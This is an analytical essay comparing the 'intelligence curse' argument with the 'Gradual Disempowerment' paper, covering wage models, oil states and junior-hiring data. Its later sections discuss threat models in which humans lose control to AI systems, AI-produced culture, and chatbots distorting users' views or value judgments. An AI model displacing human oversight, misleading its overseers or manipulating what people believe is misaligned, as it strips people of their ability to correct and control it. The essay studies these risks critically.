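# Luke Drago's intelligence curse compared with gradual disempowerment and AI power concentration

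## What the intelligence curse argument says

The intelligence curse is the argument that governments and companies will lose their reasons to invest in ordinary people once artificial intelligence can do those people's work. Luke Drago coined the name at the start of 2025, and he and Rudolf Laine developed the argument in an essay series that April. The name plays on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse institutions and poorer citizens than comparable countries. Much of the evidence for the intelligence curse comes from resource-rich countries, but political scientists dispute how strong the resource curse is.

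Several related lines of research start from the same worry, that AI will make human labor cheap. Economists of automation study what happens to wages. Researchers on "gradual disempowerment" ask whether people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. Others study whether a small group could use AI to stage a coup without human supporters. Drago and Laine focus on the link between the economics and the politics. They ask why institutions look after people, and whether that would continue if institutions no longer needed them.

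### Who wrote what

Drago named the intelligence curse, but much of the argument comes from Laine, who posts online as L Rudolf L and published first. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 28, 2024), Laine argued that AI able to replace labor will make factories, data centers and other capital matter more relative to people. In Laine's view, society will then have less incentive to care about people, and those who already hold power will become more effective and harder to dislodge.

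Drago credited Laine in *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay from early January 2025, and set out to "give this phenomenon a name and build the evidentiary case for it". The comparison with oil states and the two reasons why the powerful care about people both come from that essay, although Drago introduced the reasons with a long quotation from Laine on why industrial states came to need skilled workers and a prosperous middle class.

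On April 9, Drago and Laine published *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (2025), an early case for technology that could counter the problem. On April 24, L Rudolf L (2025) announced their full series, *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), which reused the title of Drago's essay. Its chapter on capital reworks Laine's essay, and its chapter defining the curse reworks Drago's. Drago now marks his original essay as out of date, so the series is the version to judge.

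### Two reasons to look after people

Drago and Laine use "powerful actors" to mean states, corporations and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape the world everyone else lives in. They argue that these actors care about people because people offer a return on investment, usually through taxes or profits, and because people affect who stays in power, either by voting or by posing a credible threat to a regime.

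The return on investment explains much about modern states. A government can raise tax rates, but it can only tax what people produce, so in the long run it earns more by making its citizens more productive. That gives it a selfish reason to build schools and roads, run honest courts and maintain a safety net for people who take risks. Companies have similar reasons to invest in people. Silicon Valley firms gave programmers stock options, gourmet meals and laundry service because rivals would otherwise have hired them away. This investment also leads to more investment, since educated people with money are better able to demand it.

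Drago and Laine adopt OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". But the curse would take full effect only with what they call labor-replacing AI, meaning systems that do nearly all paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people. States would then get their income from taxes on companies, and AI companies would get theirs from selling machine labor to everyone else. Landlords and energy producers would do better than ever, while ordinary people would bring in almost nothing.

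Gus Docker asked Drago who would buy the products in a September 2025 interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)*. In the transcript, which the podcast Cognitive Revolution published as *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, Drago answered that businesses would mostly sell to each other, in an economy with fewer cafes and more data centers.

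Another common objection is that some jobs, especially teaching, will stay human because people want humans to do them. Drago and Laine accept that most parents will want a human teacher, but they doubt that anyone will still have an incentive to fund the school.

A made-up example illustrates their argument. Suppose a government spends 100 on a child's schooling, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by 400. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back 120, so the schooling pays for itself (ignoring the long wait for the money). Now suppose AI competes with educated workers and the earnings gain falls to 200. The government gets back only 60 and loses 40. It breaks even when the earnings gain is about 333, since 30% of 333 is about 100.

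Voters would probably keep the school open, at least for a while. A school that costs 100 and adds 200 to earnings makes the treasury poorer but the country richer, and the country still benefits as long as the gain is above 100. A government that has to win elections would also face pressure from many parents. If the gain fell below 100, people might still want schools for their own sake, much as they want parks, but the money would have to come from somewhere other than wages. A ruler who faced no elections and cared only about revenue would close the school as soon as the gain fell below 333. Losing the economic return therefore doesn't produce neglect by itself, but it leaves people dependent on their votes and on whatever threat they pose.

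Drago conceded something close to this in the first essay, writing that in healthy democracies "the ballot box could beat the intelligence curse", but added that governments were not ready. The series gives competition between states as another reason for doubt. A state that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind one that lets the companies reinvest the money. Nobody knows how large that handicap would be. Rich democracies already spend a great deal on people who will never repay it, and they have not obviously lost out to rivals that spend less.

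In the interview Drago also argued that political weight tends to follow economic weight. The English lords who won Magna Carta could bargain with the king because they had their own property and power. Docker brought up pensioners, who still get protection although they produce little and cost a lot. Drago replied that pensioners had worked and paid in for some 40 years, and that American workers won much of retirees' treatment during the New Deal era through unrest and their bargaining position. He said a population of permanent pensioners would be "at the mercy of the next election".

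This explains how pensions began better than why they last. Retired people cannot strike, but governments still find pensions very hard to cut, in large part because old people vote. Pensioners seem to be fairly good evidence that people can protect their income by voting even when they have no labor to withhold, at least while most other voters still work and expect to grow old.

### What happens in oil states

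Drago and Laine use rentier states, which draw their income mainly from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens, to show what governments do when they can manage without their people's work. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold when rich countries' budgets depend on AI companies the way these three countries' budgets depend on oil and minerals.

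The revenue share is a flawed warning sign, because Norway is on the list and treats its citizens about as well as any country does. The share indicates how little a government would lose by neglecting its people, but not whether it does neglect them.

A comparison that Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog makes the point well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, public services grew quickly and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109, which was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa, while the president's small circle kept the money. (The match is rougher than it looks. Oman was exporting oil by the late 1960s,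 and Equatorial Guinea's boom began only in the 1990s.)

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, so they keep as much of the resource money as they safely can and hand out welfare when they fear for their rule. Oman's rulers faced a credible threat of revolt. Neither country's ruler needed the people's taxes, so on this account the two countries differed because Oman's rulers had more to fear from their people. This explanation fits Drago and Laine's scheme, but it places more weight on the people's power to threaten their rulers than on the source of revenue, which the phrase "resource curse" emphasizes.

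In the first essay, Drago wrote that rentier states produce abject poverty for everyone outside the elite "in most cases". In the series, he and Laine write "in many cases", which seems a little more careful.

### Does oil cause bad government?

Drago and Laine also contrast Norway with the Congo, where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite about $24 trillion of minerals in the ground. A reader commenting on the LessWrong announcement of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything. This seems right. The $24 trillion also refers to untapped minerals, which yield no rent. Someone replying on behalf of the series cited Terry Lynn Karl's work on oil states and Miguel Centeno's on Latin America, both of which connect how a state raises money to the kind of institutions it builds. That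 work supports the mechanism but does less to answer the objection, which was about cause and effect.

Political scientists have debated the same complaint with better data. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that earlier studies had erred by comparing different countries at one time. They followed individual countries over many decades and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian in the long run. If anything, greater reliance was associated with less authoritarian government. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data in 2014 and argued that studying the whole period together hid a change. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil. Then producing countries nationalized their industries and prices soared. Andersen and Ross found that after that, oil wealth did hinder transitions to democracy.

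If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm appeared once governments themselves controlled the income, so it matters a great deal who collects it. Whether governments will control the income from AI is an open question, since private companies own the leading systems and most countries have no such company.

Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known example, had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service and little corruption long before it found oil. It now has a sovereign wealth fund of more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry, doubted that countries at a different stage of political development could copy this,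 and Drago and Laine repeat his warning.

But the countries most likely to feel AI's effects first include many established democracies, and for them the record of oil is reassuring. A skeptic could accept everything Drago and Laine write about Equatorial Guinea and still expect Germany or Canada to avoid the same outcome. The case for worry in such countries has to rest on how AI differs from oil.

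### Why AI might be worse than oil

Drago and Laine say AI differs from oil in several ways. A government with oil money still needs people to run the state and staff the army, but AI and robots could also fill those posts. The risk that oil will run out or lose its market also pushes oil states to develop other industries that need capable workers. Saudi Arabia is courting private business under its Vision 2030 program and has somewhat loosened its restrictions on women over the same period. Drago told Docker that the timing was not a coincidence. AI keeps improving and does not run out, so a government that relied on it for income would not face the same pressure.

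Revolt seems to have worked in Oman, but Drago and Laine regard the resulting welfare state as a concession that a ruler could withdraw, and they expect AI to make similar concessions rarer. With enough automated surveillance, a government could spot nearly every serious threat early, and cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless. They conclude that autocracies with labor-replacing AI will succumb to the curse, and that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping it.

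Norway's success does not show that a democracy can look after citizens whose work has no value, because oil never made Norwegians redundant. They kept working and paying taxes, and the state kept needing them. No country has ever had a population whose work had no value. This helps Drago and Laine against the skeptic, but it also weakens their comparison with oil states, because the more AI differs from oil, the less anyone can learn about AI from those states.

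In the chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* on the social contract, Drago and Laine grant that culture and institutions have a lot of inertia and that an incentive does not make an outcome certain. But they argue that material incentives shape societies more than anything else over the long run. They borrow an example from the 2024 article *Anarchy as Architect*, by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were very effective but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and as massed infantry took over, power spread out and economic inequality fell. States had to adopt whatever arrangement won wars, whether or not it was pleasant to live under. In effect, Drago and Laine fear that AI will concentrate power as bronze did.

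Another commenter on the announcement thought economic effects of this kind were too weak and slow to deserve so much attention. The reply was that these effects speed up when everything else does, that they can appear suddenly in a crisis, as they did in the World Wars, and that leaders who foresee the incentives can act on them early. The last point is fair, though voters can look ahead too.

### The remedy, and what Drago has added

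Drago and Laine's remedy has three parts: avert, diffuse and democratize. Averting means protecting the world against AI catastrophes, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, securing old software and funding research on keeping AI systems under control. The aim is to keep fear of disaster from becoming a reason to give a few people control of AI. Diffusing means spreading AI widely, in the short term through tools that make human workers more productive instead of replacing them, and in the longer term through AI that ordinary people own and individual users control. Democratizing means tying institutions more closely to the people they serve before the economic pressure builds. Much of the plan concerns technology because Drago and Laine do not trust institutional reform to hold on its own.

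Since the series came out, the emphasis has moved further toward ownership. In *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* (2025), a May essay for Time magazine, Drago and Laine suggested that people could go from doing work to managing AI systems, and eventually to steering them as a board steers a company. They wrote that even when AI outperforms everyone, a person who owns and controls a piece of it could have real power, and would not have to hope for a basic income that might never come. This is a substantial shift in what is supposed to protect people. An owner of AI has something to bargain with, as a worker does, but somebody has to make sure that ownership starts out broad and stays that way.

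In the September interview, Drago called cheap, widely available AI necessary but not sufficient for breaking the curse. If one or two companies monopolize machine intelligence, they can keep raising the price everyone else pays. Drago acknowledged having a commercial interest here as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is building AI tools meant to leave users in control of their data.

Drago also described how a government that wants to help its citizens could still run short of money. Income tax brings in about half of US federal revenue, and corporate tax only a small share. If AI reduces total wages, revenue falls just as more people need unemployment benefits, while companies with record profits have the means to avoid paying more tax. A democracy could fix this by changing its tax code, so the problem is easier to solve than the intelligence curse itself, but it could also arrive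 much sooner.

Drago did not think the intelligence curse was inevitable. "Incentives aren't law", Drago said, citing George Washington, who stepped down when he could have held on to power. But Drago thought total automation would require stronger institutions than Norway needed to handle oil, and did not think the United States has them.

When asked what would confirm or refute the hypothesis, Drago named rising income inequality, falling economic mobility and unemployment among people just entering the workforce. All three could worsen for reasons unrelated to AI, and even while governments kept spending generously on their citizens. Public spending on schools and company spending on training would be closer to what Drago and Laine are worried about.

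## How it differs from earlier arguments about automation and inequality

Economists had worked out how AI could push down wages years before Drago and Laine wrote about it, and *The Intelligence Curse* draws on the economists' models. Most of the older work is about who would receive the income from automation and how a government could share it out, while Drago and Laine ask why a government would want to share it.

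### Machines that compete with workers

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, imagined a machine that does a worker's job exactly as well as a person does. In their model, output (Y) depends on capital (K) and the sum of human labor (H) and machine labor (M), so Y = F(K, H + M). In the short run, each extra machine lowers the wage, and the owners of capital gain exactly as much as the existing workers lose.

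For example, suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and labor, and the economy starts with one unit of capital and one human worker, who earns 0.5. Add 99 machine workers and the wage falls to 0.05. If the capital stock then grows a hundredfold, the wage returns to 0.5, but the human worker gets only 0.5% of the economy's income.

Korinek and Stiglitz thought that in the long run, if capital adjusts fully, people could be no poorer than before but earn a vanishing share of total income. People do worse if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. Demand from a growing number of machines then raises the price of land, real wages fall, and landowners end up with the gains.

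They were fairly hopeful about the remedy. A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so a government could tax the landowners' windfall and compensate workers without harming production. In a footnote, they set the politics aside as beyond the paper's scope.

Korinek and Stiglitz wrote that public education had served the interests of innovators during the industrial revolution, and that innovators may no longer have a reason to support it once machines are smart enough. They also warned that increasingly rich innovators might use their political influence to resist redistribution. They thus described a good part of the intelligence curse seven years earlier, but only in a few sentences, and did not develop it into a theory of how states would behave.

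### How far wages could fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the transition to full automation. They divide work into small tasks and assume that machines take over the simplest ones first, measuring a task's complexity by how much computing power it needs. In their model, automation raises wages at first, because the economy becomes more productive and still needs people for the other tasks. Later, workers crowd into the few remaining tasks and wages fall.

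Wages can switch abruptly from rising to falling. In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labor and the tasks depend heavily on one another. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon drop by about 85%, to where they would have been without automation. Rising wages in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence against a later collapse.

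Drago and Laine cite Korinek and Suh's work as showing that wages plummet "by default", which is a stronger claim than the work supports. Wages collapse in its two AGI scenarios, where machines become able to do every human task within 20 years or within five. They keep rising in a scenario where enough tasks always remain beyond machines, and in another they collapse and then recover as capital accumulates. Reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, could also keep wages growing. Still, anyone who already expects AI to replace labor is in effect assuming one of the scenarios in which wages collapse.

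Drago and Laine also rely on Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) for three ways that wages could fall too low to live on. AI workers could multiply much faster than factories and railroads, leaving each worker with less equipment. Land and energy could eventually limit production, as farmland did before the industrial revolution. And AIs need only hardware and power, not food, so competition could push wages below what keeps a human alive.

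Without using a model, Barnett guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of this happening within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Barnett thought faster innovation could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever, because productivity can't keep growing indefinitely. Even 1% annual growth would multiply it by about 10^129 over 30,000 years.

A common reply to these arguments is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't determine how large the gains will be, so people could always find some work to do for AIs and still not earn enough to eat.

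### A smaller share of a larger economy

Many discussions of automation focus on the labor share, the fraction of national income paid to workers. That measure can be misleading for the intelligence curse. In an economy with the production function Y = (0.5√K + 0.5√L)², where K is capital and L is labor, the two substitute for each other easily but not perfectly. The table shows what happens when capital grows from 1 to 100 and labor stays at 1.

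| | K = 1 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 30.25 |
| Wage | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Labor share | 50% | about 9% |
| Output lost if everyone stops working | 75% | about 17% |

The labor share falls sharply, but the wage is five and a half times higher. A government that taxes wages at 30% now collects 0.825 from each worker instead of 0.15. Training that makes a worker 10% more productive adds about 0.275 to output, up from 0.05, though the training also costs more because teachers earn more too. A falling labor share removes the return on investing in people only if the value of human skill also falls, as it did when 99 machine workers arrived in the earlier example.

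In the last row, however, a general strike would once have cut output by three quarters and now cuts it by about a sixth. People can therefore remain a good investment, which is one of Drago and Laine's two reasons for looking after them, while losing most of their bargaining power, which is the other.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) takes this to its limit by assuming that AI can eventually do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Workers then earn the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Their wages stay above zero because that computing power always has other productive uses. But a human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, while the world's computers might one day perform 10^54, so workers' share of income falls toward zero.

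Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. They could move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so their work must be worth at least that much in an efficient economy. Individual workers could still lose a lot, particularly if AI suddenly becomes able to do their last remaining tasks.

The argument also depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. If people in the zone without AI need land or energy, they have to compete with the AI economy for them, and Korinek and Stiglitz, as well as Barnett, expect people to lose that competition. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would also expand the supply of land and energy. Such an expansion seems more plausible for energy than for land, at least on Earth.

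If Restrepo is right, people would earn more than *The Intelligence Curse* predicts, but its worry about them losing leverage would still apply. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, and that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

### Why would anyone share the money?

Economists have also designed ways to share the income. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) suggest that governments could rely mainly on consumption taxes once AI displaces human labor. Later, AI systems might produce most of the economy's value and use much of it themselves. Taxes on human consumption could then raise too little, so Korinek and Lockwood consider taxing the AI systems. They compare this to harvesting a growing resource, where taking more now leaves less to take later.

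Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that after full automation a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They also expect poor countries to lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines and know-how that make their workers more productive.

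Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are more optimistic in *Life after work*. They expect wages to collapse under full automation but most people to end up much better off, because wages are only one source of income. All three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this view. They are right that a person can live well without a wage, but someone with no investments would need a transfer from somebody else.

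Drago and Laine think the weak point is the government, because all of these taxes need one that wants to collect them and spend the money on people who can offer little in return. Even if an economist shows that a tax on AI would not harm production, a government that depends on AI companies could still decline to impose it.

Many readers took Laine's original essay on capital to be about inequality between people, so Laine added a note explaining that the main concern was society's weaker incentive to care about people and people's shrinking ability to change society. Laine even allowed that AI might create so much wealth that a little charity from American billionaires could end poverty worldwide.

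Drago and Laine conclude from history that deliberate political choice has almost never greatly reduced inequality. They draw on *The Great Leveler*, in which the historian Walter Scheidel attributes the large reductions of the past to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. They expect redistribution by choice to be even harder when countries and companies are racing to build AI and trying to attract anyone with capital. They allow for an exception if a new political movement gains momentum, perhaps because people without jobs have more time for politics.

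Scheidel's history is good evidence that people will enter the AI era with very unequal wealth, but weaker evidence that governments will neglect them. Rich democracies have built up schools, pensions and health care over long periods of peace without making incomes anywhere near equal, so people can be well looked after even when others are far richer.

The way inequality fell in the past may support Drago and Laine's argument more than the fact that it fell violently. The Black Death raised wages because it made workers scarce, and governments that drafted millions of soldiers had reason to keep the soldiers' families on their side. Labor-replacing AI would make workers abundant and could make soldiers unnecessary.

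### Would today's rich stay on top?

Laine's argument about capital starts from the observation that talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX far surpassed it. Gifted people are rare and hard to identify, and many care more about their work than about the highest offer.

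An AI that does the work of a researcher or engineer has none of these drawbacks, because anyone who can pay for the computers can run as many copies as they like. Drago and Laine suggest that investors could one day fund hundreds of start-ups run entirely by AI, without looking for human founders. People who start with little would then lose their best route to wealth and power, and those who had capital when labor-replacing AI arrived would keep a permanent advantage. Drago and Laine imagine someone explaining a family's high status by saying that an uncle had been on the technical staff at OpenAI.

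Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, replied that owning capital has not protected elites in the past. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with enormous wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Millidge drew a gloomier lesson from this than Laine did. He suggested that human owners as a whole could lose power to AI systems in the same way.

The example counts against the idea that anyone who is rich now will stay on top. Aristocrats' fortunes depended heavily on which kind of capital they held. Most owned farmland, and cheap imported grain cut their rents in the late nineteenth century, while some who owned coal or city land did very well. Trammell and Patel's prediction is narrower than Laine's. They expect the future to belong to the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors. They note that ordinary Americans could not use their retirement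 accounts to buy a direct stake in Musk's AI company xAI, while the sultan of Oman could buy one.

But the English entrepreneurs won partly because landowners could not buy the same talent. If AI lets money buy talent, as Laine expects, the next challenger will not have that advantage. Laine's claim looks strongest for people who own or control AI and can keep control of it, and much weaker for someone with a large house and a pension.

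### Automation from the bottom up

Drago and Laine also describe how companies would move from today's workforce to one made up mostly of AI. They call the process pyramid replacement, because a typical large office-based company has many junior employees at the bottom and a few senior ones at the top. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work better and faster for $10,000 a year.

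Most companies would start by hiring fewer juniors, and then almost none, without firing anyone. Layoffs would follow as the systems improved, often during a recession that gave managers an excuse, and the cuts would climb through middle management until only the top executives were left. In the final stage, which Drago and Laine call their most speculative, some boards would replace the executives too. They expect regulation, unions and cautious managers to slow this down, and senior jobs that depend on prestige or personal relationships to last longer.

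In their Time essay, Drago and Laine cited a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The forecast is not evidence that the process has begun, but several studies from 2025 come closer to showing that it has.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and ranked occupations by exposure to AI. In the August 2025 version of their paper, they found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, after accounting for shocks to individual companies. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

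Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied résumés and job postings covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American companies. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters fell by about 8% relative to other companies within six quarters, while senior employment kept rising. Most of the drop came from slower hiring rather than dismissals, as Drago and Laine predicted for the first stage.

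Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. Two years after ChatGPT came out, chatbots had not measurably changed pay or hours in any of those occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. However, averages across all ages could hide losses among young workers, and Danish employers may have adopted AI differently from employers elsewhere.

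Skeptics of the American results note that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and that technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found that their result held when they left out technology companies, which answers part of this objection. The study of adopters has a different weakness, because a company that advertises for AI specialists may also be reorganizing for other reasons.

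On balance, the American studies are decent evidence that AI had begun to reduce junior hiring by 2025. They provide much less evidence on whether automation will reach senior jobs. If AI only does junior work, companies that stop hiring juniors will eventually run short of experienced people and have to start training juniors again. Pyramid replacement requires AI to master the senior jobs before that shortage arrives.

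## How it compares with gradual disempowerment

If AI does master senior jobs too, companies and governments could run with hardly any people in them. Drago and Laine ask how the people at the top would then treat everyone else. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors ask whether even those people would stay in control. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, came out in late January 2025, a few weeks after Drago's first essay. They argue that humanity could slowly and permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI tries to seize power. They think this could plausibly end in human extinction or something similarly bad.

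### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution "aligned" with people when its actions fit their interests. Some of this alignment is explicit, because people can vote out a government or stop buying from a company. Some is implicit, because institutions need human labor and cooperation to function. For example, a ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey. Nobody designed this implicit safeguard, so people could lose it without noticing.

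AI could weaken both kinds of alignment in all three systems. In the economy, people would lose their wages and make fewer of the decisions about what to produce. In culture, AI systems would make more of what people read and watch, and more people would have AI companions. In the state, AI would do the work of officials and soldiers, and AI companies would replace workers as the main source of taxes.

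Losses in one system can also spread to the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits lobbying for laws that speed up automation, and AI-written media could make those laws popular. The government would then collect more tax from AI companies and have less reason to listen to people who had lost their jobs.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may still grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get basic necessities. David Duvenaud, a co-author, described how the first could lead to the second in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. People might live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy kept doubling, but eventually something basic, such as land or energy, would become scarce. Keeping an acre for a few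 human families might then look "criminally decadent" when the same resources could support millions of virtual beings.

People could be rich and still lose out. For example, if they receive 1% of an economy a thousand times the size of today's, they have ten times today's income. But if land prices also rise a thousandfold, they can afford only a hundredth as much land as they can today. People who already owned land would be fine, as long as somebody enforced their title to it. Duvenaud called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and admitted that humans might keep collecting a small rent forever.

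### What the arguments share

Like Drago and Laine, Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as evidence. They write that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, which is close to the main claim of the intelligence curse.

They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people, companies and governments stop paying for human skills before AI can replace them, because they expect it soon will. For example, the school that pays for itself through taxes on a child's extra earnings already loses money if the government expects AI to wipe out those earnings halfway through the child's career. The incentive to neglect people could therefore appear many years before labor-replacing AI arrives, or even if it never does.

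Both works draw on *Anarchy as Architect* to explain the effects of competition between states. Drago and Laine adapt its model, in which each possible society has a level of welfare and of competitiveness against other states. In this model, a new technology can make better societies possible and still leave people worse off.

Suppose AI raises a free society's welfare from 8 to 10 and its competitiveness from 7 to 9. A police state's welfare stays at 3, but its competitiveness rises from 5 to 12. Before AI, the free society was both the better place to live and the more competitive state. Afterward it is an even better place to live, but if states need a competitiveness of at least 11 to survive, only the police state will.

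This conclusion depends heavily on how far behind a state could fall and still survive. Costa Rica has survived without an army since 1948, and many small democracies survive next to much stronger states with the help of allies and treaties. Weaker states would be less safe if AI made conquest quick and easy. Neither group estimates the cutoff, though both arguments depend on it.

The two groups also read history similarly. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because those states needed them, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Drago and Laine cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed societies toward rigid hierarchy, while industry rewarded states that had educated workers and wealthy consumers.

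The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had worked fully independently. Duvenaud reviewed drafts of the series and helped word one of its aims, which is to prolong the period when powerful actors need humans. The series also links to the paper in its introduction.

### Who would be in charge?

Drago and Laine describe the powerful actors of the future as "likely human-controlled (at least for a while)", so in the intelligence curse some people stay in charge and neglect the rest. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how the people in charge could lose control too, without anyone intending it. A manager might let AI choose suppliers because rivals do, and a minister might let it draft a law because it drafts well. Each decision could be reasonable, but after enough of them even presidents and chief executives would be approving choices they did not understand and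 could not reverse.

Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, doubted in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that leaders would let this happen. He argued that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital, and if they do, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Society might become extremely unequal, but humans would still run it. Davidson could not see how the few dozen people who control the leading countries and AI companies would lose power if their AI told them the truth.

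Davidson guessed that, if researchers solve AI alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He found the paper more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while a few owners keep it, which he noted is much closer to the intelligence curse.

Kulveit replied that, contrary to Davidson's assumption, the person nominally in charge of an institution often serves it more than they control it. Kulveit's example was Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. Its distant predecessors collected customs for kings who had a large say in how it was done and could spend the money. It still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say. Kulveit argued that an institution's AI would likewise serve the institution. If a government's AI served the state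 in general, officials would come to rubber-stamp its decisions. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight.

Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later monarchs yielded peacefully. This is a good point about the seventeenth century, but royal power in Britain kept shrinking for two centuries afterward without another revolution, and no monarch managed to reverse the decline.

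Davidson asked why officeholders would not see the change coming and adjust the AI's goals. Kulveit's account fits large bureaucracies well, but the founder of an AI company who holds most of the votes has much more freedom than a modern king. Human elites therefore seem likely to stay in power longer than the paper suggests. Even Duvenaud thinks gradual disempowerment will most likely get only partway before a failure of AI alignment causes humans to lose control more quickly.

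### Culture

Culture matters much more in *Gradual Disempowerment* than in the intelligence curse. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Ideas have always needed people to hold them, so a group whose beliefs left it unable to work or fight tended to disappear, along with its beliefs. Once human labor no longer matters, a group could prosper with beliefs that are terrible for the people who hold them. Davidson, who disagreed with much of the paper, thought this was a great point.

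AI systems would also produce most culture. Davidson expected people to keep control as customers, because they would still have the money, and to copy others whose lives were visibly going well. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what customers want. He said anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan influence even Elon Musk's thinking, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them.

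A more hopeful commenter argued that even if only 1% of the AI systems producing content took humanity's side, their work might be entertaining enough to compete. The commenter's example was Louis XVI's court, which read Voltaire despite his hostility to it because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were nearly as witty, and AI could make that kind of wit abundant.

The danger could also come through ordinary work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, examines cases where AI leaves a person with a distorted view of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. Deferring to AI is not harmful in itself, but teams of people and AI might reflect human values less well than people working alone and still outcompete them by being faster or more capable.

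Drago and Laine treat culture mainly as a source of inertia. They mention that a future underclass might accept its position, as most feudal peasants did, and they recommend fact-checking systems and tools for avoiding addictive content. But they rely on democracy to override bad incentives, and voters can do that only if they still recognize their own interests. "Gradual Disempowerment" helps fill this gap in their argument.

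### What happens to a basic income?

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, the obvious response to mass unemployment, shifts the burden from the economy to the state. People would no longer depend on wages, but they would depend much more on the state just when it had less need of them.

Suppose a household has an income of 50, with 40 from wages and 10 from the government. If the government halves its payments, the household loses 10% of its income. After automation, the same household receives 100, with 5 from wages and 95 from the government. Halving the payments would then take away almost half its income. The household would still have 52.5, slightly more than before automation, but it would have little bargaining power to resist further cuts.

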